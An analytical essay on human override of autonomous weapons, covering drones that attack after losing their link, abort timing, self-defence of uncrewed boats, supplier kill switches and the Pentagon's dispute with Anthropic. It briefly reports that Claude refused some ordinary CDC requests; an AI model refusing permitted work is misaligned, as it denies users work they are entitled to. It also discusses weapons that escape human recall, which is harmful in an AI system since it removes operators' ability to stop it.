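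Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, works in a similar way. Its operator locks it on to a target, and it continues the attack if the signal disappears, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drone follows a patch of contrast and movement without recognising what the object is, so it could not detect for itself that a bus had pulled up beside a targeted truck.

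| System | Who chooses the target | After lock-on, with a working link | After the link fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog module | Pilot | The pilot twice took back control | Designed to complete the attack | A demonstration that a reporter watched |
| Bumblebee | Crew | Not reported | Completed its attack on a building | One combat flight |
| VGI-9 module | Pilot | The pilot can make small corrections | Completes the attack | Manufacturers' descriptions to CSIS |
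| TFL-1 module | Operator | Not reported | Completes the attack | Trade press |
| Molniya, radio version | Operator | Not reported | Continues the attack | CSIS's analysis |

The ability to intervene may give an operator very little control. While the link is up, the pilot of a drone using the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. The manufacturers' description to CSIS does not establish whether the pilot can also make it miss the tank altogether. However, CSIS does say that Ukrainian practice generally allows operators to override autonomous functions.

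### How much time the operator has

Makers have been extending the distance at which a drone can lock on to a target, so that it can lock on from outside the enemy's jamming. NORDA's early modules locked on at 400 metres and its fifth version at 2,000. The Fourth Law's system reached 1,000 metres by July 2026. CSIS reports that Russia's portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment.

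A longer lock-on distance gives the operator more time to abort. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second and loses its link 300 metres from the target. If it locks on at 400 metres, an abort command could reach it for about three seconds after lock-on. If it locks on at 1,000 metres, the operator has about 23 seconds, and at 2,000 metres about 57.

In every case, nobody can recall the drone in the last ten seconds. A manually flown drone would usually crash or miss once it entered the jamming, so a bus that arrived in those seconds would probably be safe, but a drone with terminal guidance still reaches the target.

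Signal delay shortens the operator's time further. CSIS reports that FPV pilots face delays of two to three seconds. In the earlier example of a munition diving at a truck, the operator pressed the abort three seconds before impact, and the munition needed a second and a half to pull clear. If the command took two seconds to arrive, it would come half a second too late, even without jamming.

### The turn to cable

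Both armies have also adopted drones that, like some Spike missiles, trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only that service. An adviser to Ukraine's president reported on November 19 that Russian forces had increased their use of cable-controlled Molniya drones in several areas (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

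The cable is the best way so far to resist jamming while keeping a human override. The pilot can see the bus and steer away until the last moment, however strong the jamming. Terminal guidance also gets the drone through the jamming, but the pilot can no longer steer it away.

The limits of machine vision may have helped the cable spread. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets or adapt the software to new surroundings, and generally needed some communication with that operator. A cable provides that communication and needs no training data.

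CSIS points out that the cable adds weight, reduces the explosive load and limits endurance, and that the radio-controlled Molniya avoids all three problems by using onboard vision. An army that wants to strike at long range with a cheap drone therefore has a strong reason to give up the ability to abort late in the attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone.

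Nor does the spread of cable show that pilots are aborting more attacks. It shows only that more of them could.

### The V2U loses its modem

Russia's V2U drone, by contrast, gave up its link to operators. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U's self-targeting in June 2025. At that time, the drone still had a form of override that let operators take manual control through a mobile-phone network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier, according to UNITED24 Media.

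V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the phone network. Those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, CSIS reports. Removing the modem meant that Ukraine had no control signal to jam and Russian officers could not call off the drone.

The findings CSIS reports from dismantled drones are some of the strongest public evidence that a military has given up an override for protection against jamming, because they are based on hardware rather than a manufacturer's brochure. However, the examiners were Ukrainian, and CSIS does not report how many drones they took apart.

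Evidence about what the V2U decides without an operator is weaker. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign of autonomous target selection and group decision-making. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still carried modems, so an operator might have redirected the group, and people watching from the ground could not have told the difference.

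Even with video, experts have trouble telling whether a person was steering a weapon. After the maker of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, reported hits on fast-moving sea drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage of one strike and concluded from the Lancet's manoeuvres that a person had probably steered it to the end.

The same uncertainty surrounds an older case from Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but Just Security notes that its manufacturer disputes this.

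CSIS publications differ on how far Russia has got with autonomy. The report on Russia's drones concludes that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". In another CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but they also describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The claims are probably compatible, because "end-to-end" is a stricter standard that includes planning a route and choosing how to strike as well as selecting a target. Under either definition, an officer can't cancel an attack by radio if the drone has no receiver.

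### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe no human was steering it. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it was supposed to pick its exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

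The drone was a Molniya, so Russia now flies this airframe with a radio, with a cable and, it seems, with no link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence for the version with no link. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

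The case is fairly strong, though most of it depends on Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. CSIS's report on Russia also refers to civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case is the first may depend on how much documentation is required.

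With an override, someone watching live video might have seen people running and turned the drone away. But local air defence officials say Russia had been deliberately aiming these test flights at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. A commander who sends an armed drone to a petrol station in a city has already accepted that civilians may die, and an override would help only if that commander wanted to use it.

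Kramer notes that earlier pilotless drones flew to preprogrammed coordinates, and their operators could not necessarily recall them either. But the people who launched this drone no longer knew exactly what it would hit. An override matters more in that situation because more can go wrong after launch that nobody foresaw.

Ukraine has run similar experiments. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut in 2024. The article calls the test a one-off, and the manufacturer is the only source for it. If the account is accurate, the main safeguard was the choice of area, since the drones had no instructions to spare anyone inside it. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, where no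 deaths have been reported.

Such weapons may be spreading beyond trials. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" can also mean navigation alone, so the drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets.

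### Counting aborts

The figures above don't include how often operators sent an abort, how often the drone received it, or how often the drone turned away in time. An army would need all three to judge how well an override works.

Counting hits can hide failed aborts. Suppose operators try to abort 50 of 1,000 attacks, 40 of the commands arrive, and the drone turns away in time in 38 cases. The override has worked 76 percent of the time, and the other 12 attacks end in explosions that look the same on video as intended ones. If 1 percent of Ukraine's 819,737 confirmed strikes had followed a failed abort, the total would include more than 8,000 such strikes, and nobody outside the units involved could tell.

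The data for a better count may already exist. A ground station could log every abort that an operator sends, and a second drone often films the result, as one did at Borysivka. Together, the log and the video would show whether the attack stopped, but not why it continued if it didn't, because a drone that never received the command behaves just like one that rejected it. To distinguish the two cases, the drone would have to send back an acknowledgement, which jamming might also block.

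Armies do not seem well organised to learn from such records. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that, despite the evidence from the drone war, learning across nations remains "largely unstructured and fragmented". The failure database that US senators have proposed would help if units reported failed aborts to it. Investigations of peacetime accidents, such as those involving the American Predators and Reapers described earlier, reconstruct events in much more detail but cover only a few flights. The Predator and Reaper cases concerned control of the aircraft, not attempts to cancel an attack.

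Testing could fill much of the gap, because a tester can send aborts while jamming the link at a known strength. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be an obvious choice to run these tests on American weapons, so the proposal to cut its funding by two-thirds is badly timed. To show with 95 percent confidence that an abort fails less than 1 percent of the time at a given level of jamming, a tester needs about 300 successful aborts in a row. The trials need not be expensive, because an unarmed drone that turns away can fly again, and a handful of drones might be enough for all 300.

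## May an uncrewed platform use force to protect itself?

Lawyers disagree about whether a gun on an uncrewed patrol boat may fire to protect the boat when nobody is aboard. Unlike most attack drones in Ukraine, such a boat is meant to return. It may cost more than a million dollars and spend days alone at sea, where a few people with a rope can tow it away. US policy lets it carry, without senior review, a gun that chooses its own targets, as long as an operator can stop the gun.

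### Guns and jammers without a senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d(3) of Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they engage "materiel targets" to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

The exemption covers materiel, which means equipment and not people, though equipment often has people in it. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets, so a speedboat with four sailors aboard presumably counts too. If one of the sailors climbed onto the uncrewed boat, the exemption would not cover a gun that selected him as its target.

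Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out that its exemption from senior approval required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition, so the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without senior approval.

He also notes that paragraph 1.2.d(3) lacks a limit that applies when supervised weapons defend bases or crewed ships. In those cases, the exemption covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. As written, the policy therefore gives a gun defending an uncrewed boat more freedom than one defending a crewed ship, because the boat's gun may also engage a single slow craft that an operator has had ten minutes to look at. This is odd, since speed is the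 best argument for letting a gun choose its own targets. The Department of Defense's flow chart for deciding which weapons need review has the same omission, so it is probably deliberate.

A sailor on deck can unplug a gun even when the radio is jammed. On an uncrewed boat, supervision depends on the radio, so the gun must either have a link that withstands jamming or hold fire by default when it loses contact.

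Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers. These weapons don't have to be operator-supervised or defensive. The exemption is mostly reasonable, because the direct effect of jamming ends when the jammer stops. But a jammer on an uncrewed boat is only metres from the boat's own receiver, so it could drown out the operator's stop command far more easily than an enemy jammer several kilometres away. Engineers can avoid this by using separate frequencies or by pausing the jammer to listen. Jamming is also of little use against a crew who steer by hand and try to tow the boat away with a rope.

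Pentagon acquisition guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use the weapon outside its exempted role without specific approval. For example, they would need approval to seek out and attack targets with a gun exempted for defending a boat.

### Drones that other navies took

On December 15, 2016, a Chinese naval ship launched a small boat and picked up an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider's mother ship, the USNS Bowditch, was trying to recover it at the time. The incident took place within 500 yards, according to Cronk in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The Americans radioed to demand the glider back, but the Chinese ship sailed away. China returned it four days later (DoD News, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016).

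Iran made the next attempt on the night of August 29, 2022, when a support ship of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) took a Saildrone Explorer, a small unarmed surveillance craft, in tow in the Gulf. The U.S. Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians dropped the line and left about four hours later, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

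Three days after that attempt began, an Iranian frigate took two more Saildrones from the Red Sea. According to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), two US destroyers stayed nearby and talked to the frigate's crew until the drones were released the next morning, 18 hours after the Americans first saw the frigate approach. Iranian state media said that the drones had endangered shipping, according to Al Arabiya's *US Navy says vessels seized by Iran were unarmed posed no risk* (2022). The US Navy replied that the drones had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane.

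The United States recovered all four craft, and no shots are reported in these accounts. But crewed American ships were nearby each time, which would often not be the case if a navy spread hundreds of uncrewed boats across an ocean.

The response was different in September 2026, when the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats trying to steal a drone* (Toropin, 2026) reports that American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that they said were trying to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats a day earlier, with several fishermen missing. If both reports describe the same event, either fishermen were stealing a drone or American forces misjudged what they were doing, and Toropin does not establish which. Other US units destroyed the boats, since the Saildrone was unarmed.

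In December the IRGC claimed to have captured a more valuable prize, a Corsair, a 24-foot American boat with a top speed of 35 knots. The IRGC values it at more than $1.5 million, according to *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The IRGC says it broke into the boat's control system and steered it ashore. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) argues that this is unlikely because the link would be heavily encrypted, and that a breakdown or a physical capture is more probable. Iran had good reason to want a Corsair, because the US Navy had used three of them, packed with explosives, to attack an Iranian submarine depot in July.

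### Self-defence with nobody aboard

In war, the United States does not need to claim self-defence to fire on an enemy navy's boat, which is a lawful target. Fishermen are civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers could argue about whether towing away a drone counts. The legal problem is harder in peacetime, when a state may generally use force against another only in self-defence.

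Armed forces often rely on "unit self-defence", under which a commander may use force to protect a unit from a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. US doctrine has traditionally applied this to any "force element", including its personnel. That wording suggests that the element is more than its personnel, so an uncrewed boat could qualify. US rules also make unit self-defence an obligation, according to Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014).

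However, the same article argues that unit self-defence is only a concept in rules of engagement, with no legal basis of its own. If that is right, a commander defending an empty boat needs another legal basis for using force. Personal self-defence does not apply, because nobody is on the boat. That leaves the state's right of self-defence, which under the UN Charter arises if an "armed attack" occurs.

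The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, it did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be an armed attack, but that ship had a crew. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, an article in a Columbia University journal, reads both cases as rejecting the idea that every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. Towing away an undamaged drone seems unlikely to qualify as one.

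The United States sets a lower threshold for using force in self-defense. Its naval handbook rejects the court's "most grave" test, according to SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a critique by a Chinese think tank, which argues that such a change should have been negotiated. There is also a practical argument for the US position. *Disruptive Technology* points out that an attacker can now degrade an opponent's combat capability without risking casualties. If a navy may never respond with force, a rival could seize its uncrewed boats one at a time.

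Even if the owner has a right to respond, any force it uses must be necessary and proportionate. An article from SPIL Mumbai, an Indian international law group, argues that ramming or water cannon can justify a kinetic response if they cause significant property damage, even when nobody is hurt. That argument would not help a navy whose drone was being towed away undamaged. The alternative to force is to claim compensation, which the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* lists among Türkiye's options after an American F-16 shot down one of its armed drones.

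The seizures of 2016 and 2022 count against lethal force in peacetime, since it is hard to call killing necessary when negotiation recovered every craft within four days. They are weaker evidence for a boat that carries secrets, because China could return it after its engineers had learned from it.

### What sovereign immunity adds

The Pentagon said the glider that China took was a "sovereign immune vessel". A warship on the high seas is immune from the authority of every state except its own, so another navy may not board or detain it in peacetime. LiveLaw's *Sinking A Warship, Testing A Charter* cites an arbitration over the Argentine ship ARA Libertad for the rule that even temporary detention violates this immunity. If the rule covers drones, both China and Iran broke it, however quickly they returned the craft.

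The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline, which makes it difficult to class an uncrewed vessel as one. The United States has nevertheless updated its commander's handbook to class uncrewed vessels as warships, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*. An article on the naval affairs site CIMSEC gives this some support, arguing that "manning" a vessel need not mean having people physically aboard.

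A drone that isn't a warship might still be immune as a government ship on non-commercial service, and some definitions of a ship are broad enough to include it. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that one pollution treaty covers "a vessel of any type whatsoever". The argument seems stronger for a 24-foot boat than for a glider that a sailor can lift out of the water.

Immunity gives the owner a strong claim to get the craft back, but it does not by itself authorise shooting, because a state can violate immunity without committing an armed attack. The owner may also honestly misunderstand what the other side is doing. A captain who finds a small craft drifting near a shipping lane may want to remove a hazard, as Iran said it was doing in 2022.

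### A jammed boat and three strangers

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun is working in a busy strait at night, in peacetime, when it loses its link to its operator. Its radar shows three small craft 2 km away, approaching at 20 knots, which will reach it in a little over three minutes. That would be plenty of time for the operator to look at them, but without the link the operator can't see the video or send a command.

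If the gun fires without a link, nobody can stop it, so it no longer seems to meet the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon. A programme to allow this should therefore go through senior review. A developer could reply that the definition concerns the weapon's design, and that a back-up radio is enough even if the enemy defeats it. That reading would remove most of the definition's value, because an uncrewed boat most needs supervision when someone is interfering with it.

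The expected harms also count against firing. If killing an innocent crew is 50 times as bad as losing the boat, firing does more good than harm only when the chance that the craft are hostile is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. This assumes that the deaths of hostile sailors count for nothing, and the threshold would be higher if they counted. The jamming makes it more likely that the craft are hostile, but the jammer may be on shore and aimed at someone else.

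| Response | What it protects | What it gives up | Can a human still reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed defence | The boat and its secrets, if the gun wins | Possibly the lives of everyone in the three craft | No, once the gun has hit someone |
| Disabling itself | People nearby, and the owner if a captor would have turned the boat or gun against others | The chance to escape | Yes, if the boat only locks its controls and the owner gets it back; no, if it wrecks or sinks itself |
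| Erasing its data | Keys, software and recordings | Anything it had not yet transmitted; perhaps remote control, if the command keys go too | Partly: a depot can reload software, but not lost recordings |
| Accepting capture | People nearby, and the chance of getting an intact boat back | The boat for now, and any secrets the captor can extract | Yes for the boat, through talks or a nearby warship; no for the secrets |

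The boat can respond in stages. It should probably first turn away, switch on its lights and broadcast a warning, all of which an operator can undo if the link returns. A Corsair could outrun many small craft, though a wind-driven Saildrone could not. If the other vessel keeps approaching, the boat can lock its gun. It should erase its secrets only when somebody boards it or takes it in tow, because the navy shouldn't lose a night's recordings when a fishing boat passes close. It would then not resist capture, and a beacon would transmit its position for as long as possible.

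An explosive charge that goes off when someone boards the vessel would protect its secrets better than erasing them, but it would kill the boarders. It would be armed defence that gives them no chance to surrender, even if its designer called it anti-tamper protection.

A rule against firing encourages theft, but firing risks escalation, because crews who have towed away drones without resistance may not expect the next one to shoot. Baker (2025) warns in *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed craft in confrontations short of war, that such encounters might "unexpectedly ignite" when one side misjudges how the other will respond. A navy worried about theft can keep a crewed ship or helicopter within reach, as the US Navy did in 2022, so that people who can see who is approaching the craft decide whether to use force.

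In war, the captor has no reason to return the boat, so letting it be captured is a greater loss and erasing its data matters more. Hostile sailors are lawful targets, but the boat's targeting system must still distinguish them from fishermen.

So far the US Navy has relied heavily on sending craft whose loss it can accept. After the incidents of 2016, August 2022 and September 2026, American officials stressed that the drones were unclassified, commercially available or free of sensitive data. The officials had an obvious interest in playing down the losses, but the policy is sensible for a surveillance drone. It is harder to follow for a boat that carries a gun or half a ton of explosives, because a captor can use those without learning any secrets.

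## Who else can disable a weapon besides its commander?

The term "human override" does not specify who has control, and a weapon's commander, its supplier and the state that exported it may want to stop it at different times. If a patrol boat were stolen and its gun turned on its former owners, they would want to be able to switch the gun off remotely, but they would be much less happy to learn that the boat's manufacturer or the exporting country could do the same during one of their own patrols.

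### Fast switches and slow ones

A commander normally stops a weapon by sending it a command. A supplier or exporting state can do the same if it has a valid key and can reach the weapon's receiver, but it usually relies on slower methods.

| Method | Who can usually use it | How soon it takes effect | Can it stop a munition in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a disabling command | The commander, and anyone else with a valid key and a link | Seconds | Yes, if the signal gets through |
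| Refuse to issue new keys, for example for the encrypted military GPS signal | The state that generates the keys | When the current keys expire | Not normally |
| Cut a service, such as satellite communications | The company that runs it, or that company's government | At once | Only if the munition needs the service in flight |
| Withhold software or threat data | The developer or the exporting state | Weeks to years, as the enemy changes its equipment | No |
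| Withhold spare parts | The manufacturer or the exporting state | Months to years | No |
| Enforce a limit in a contract | The supplier | As long as the lawyers take | No |

Denying a weapon a service it depends on can be as effective as sending it a disabling command. In September 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to the Crimean coast for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, but later corrected this because it had never been on there. SpaceX could thwart the attack without access to the drones.

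A weapon's manufacturer and the manufacturer's government usually each hold part of the power to disable it. The manufacturer has the engineers, the source code and often the key that signs new software. The government may have none of these, but it can forbid the manufacturer from exporting an update or a gearbox.

How much an owner depends on the supplier varies by weapon. Loitering munitions with charged batteries and loaded keys need little further support. A patrol boat meant to serve for 15 years needs engine parts, charts and software fixes, so its owner relies on the supplier's goodwill for much longer.

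### NSPM-11's assurance clause

The presidential memorandum that ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09 also contains an assurance clause, which requires national security agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

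The clause puts a supplier's stop function in the same category as enemy interference. This makes sense to a commander whose drone stops working mid-mission, because the mission fails whoever was responsible. A supplier's good intentions are irrelevant, since the clause prohibits having the capability, not just using it.

No agency can satisfy the clause if it is taken literally, because an enemy with a jammer or a rifle can degrade or disable many AI-guided drones. Officials will presumably read the part about adversaries as a demand for reasonable security, like the one in Directive 3000.09. The part about companies is easier to take literally.

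It is unclear whether federal approval would make a supplier's stop function acceptable. In the memorandum, the exception for approval follows "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. But the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also applies it to disabling and degrading, and requires the approval to come first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the clause the same way, summarizing it as no "kill switches". On this reading, the Pentagon could still let a supplier shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency, provided the supplier needed the Pentagon's consent each time.

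Agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company from using a stop function, but it can't remove the function. To remove it, the government would have to run the AI on computers it controls and hold the only keys that can change the software.

The White House also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and correct problems, but its definition does not specify who. A supplier that monitored its model's outputs and corrected its mistakes would meet this definition but might violate the assurance clause. The memorandum's stated aim of safeguarding "the constitutional chain of command" suggests that control belongs to commanders and the officials above them.

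To enforce these policies, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies. This includes the companies' work as subcontractors. An agency may terminate for default, which means the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

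A company that built a stop function but never used it would breach the assurance clause just by having the capability, but it might not show the pattern of conduct that the termination rule requires. Termination is also an awkward remedy if the military depends on the product, because it removes the system the clause is supposed to keep available. The waivers let an agency postpone that problem for a year.

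### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Three months before the memorandum, the Pentagon had declared the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it feared the company might disable its product during a war. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

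In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

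Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not give way by February 27, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were at odds, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

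Amodei refused, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3.

The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. One of his reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal by the legal news blog Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record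 connected the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

### A limit on paper and a switch in the machine

A contract clause against autonomous warfare does not give a supplier the technical means to stop it. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else, and could then have complained, sued or ended the contract.

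Anthropic also could not switch off a model it had delivered. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test before anyone uses it in operations. By August the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access.

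Anthropic controls what it puts into the next version of its model, and the appeals court in Washington treated this as the real danger. In May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability instead, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

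A supplier's design choices can block a government user without anyone intervening at the time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. But an unintended refusal during a military operation could harm a commander as much as a deliberate one.

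Michael also recalled in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its red lines. If his account is accurate, company executives would have had a say in urgent military decisions, and a phone call would be far too slow for a munition in a ten-second dive. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

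The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 the California court set aside one designation, made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the question of trust. Under the order, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

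On September 25 the Washington court upheld a second designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This designation rested on a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that the law didn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic's training shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

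The majority identified a real form of dependence, but it is much weaker than a kill switch. If Anthropic trained a new version to refuse military work, the Pentagon could detect this in testing and keep the old version while it looked for another supplier. The old version would become outdated, but it would not fail during an attack. The same reasoning would apply to nearly every supplier of software that needs regular replacement, including whoever replaces Anthropic.

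In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement supporting the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) reasonably objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around software if a lawyer may later decide that the plan breaches the contract. But the Pentagon could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, as Amodei had suggested. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, eventually ordered Claude off military systems within 180 days.

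Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

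The arrangement with Anthropic would probably satisfy the assurance clause on two counts, since the company could not disable a deployed model and the Pentagon tested every replacement. It is less clear whether a contract that forbids a use counts as a capability to "prevent use". The Pentagon would probably argue that it does, but an officer willing to breach the contract could ignore a contractual ban, but not a stop function.

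### The supposed F-35 kill switch

American allies had the same fear about the United States in 2025. That March, the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also ground their countries' F-35s, the American stealth fighters that many European air forces fly or have on order. A spokesman for the German arms maker Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour, but that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission planning system.

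The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch. Switzerland's defence ministry said nobody could block its aircraft remotely, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not remote-controlled. Nobody in the debate produced public evidence of a hidden disabling command.

The denials do not refute the spokesman's second point. An F-35 compares the radar signals it detects with a library of known threats, called mission data. Most operators rely on facilities in the United States to prepare this library, and they also use American logistics software and draw spare parts from a shared international pool. An F-35 with an old library can still take off, but its pilot may not recognise a new enemy radar.

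Losing the parts would ground a fleet gradually. A country that started with 24 aircraft ready to fly and lost a tenth of the remaining ones each month would have 12 left after six or seven months. This would be a serious weakness in a long war but would matter much less in the first week, when a kill switch would be most damaging. Embargoes can also fail. The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, and Iran kept some of them flying for decades.

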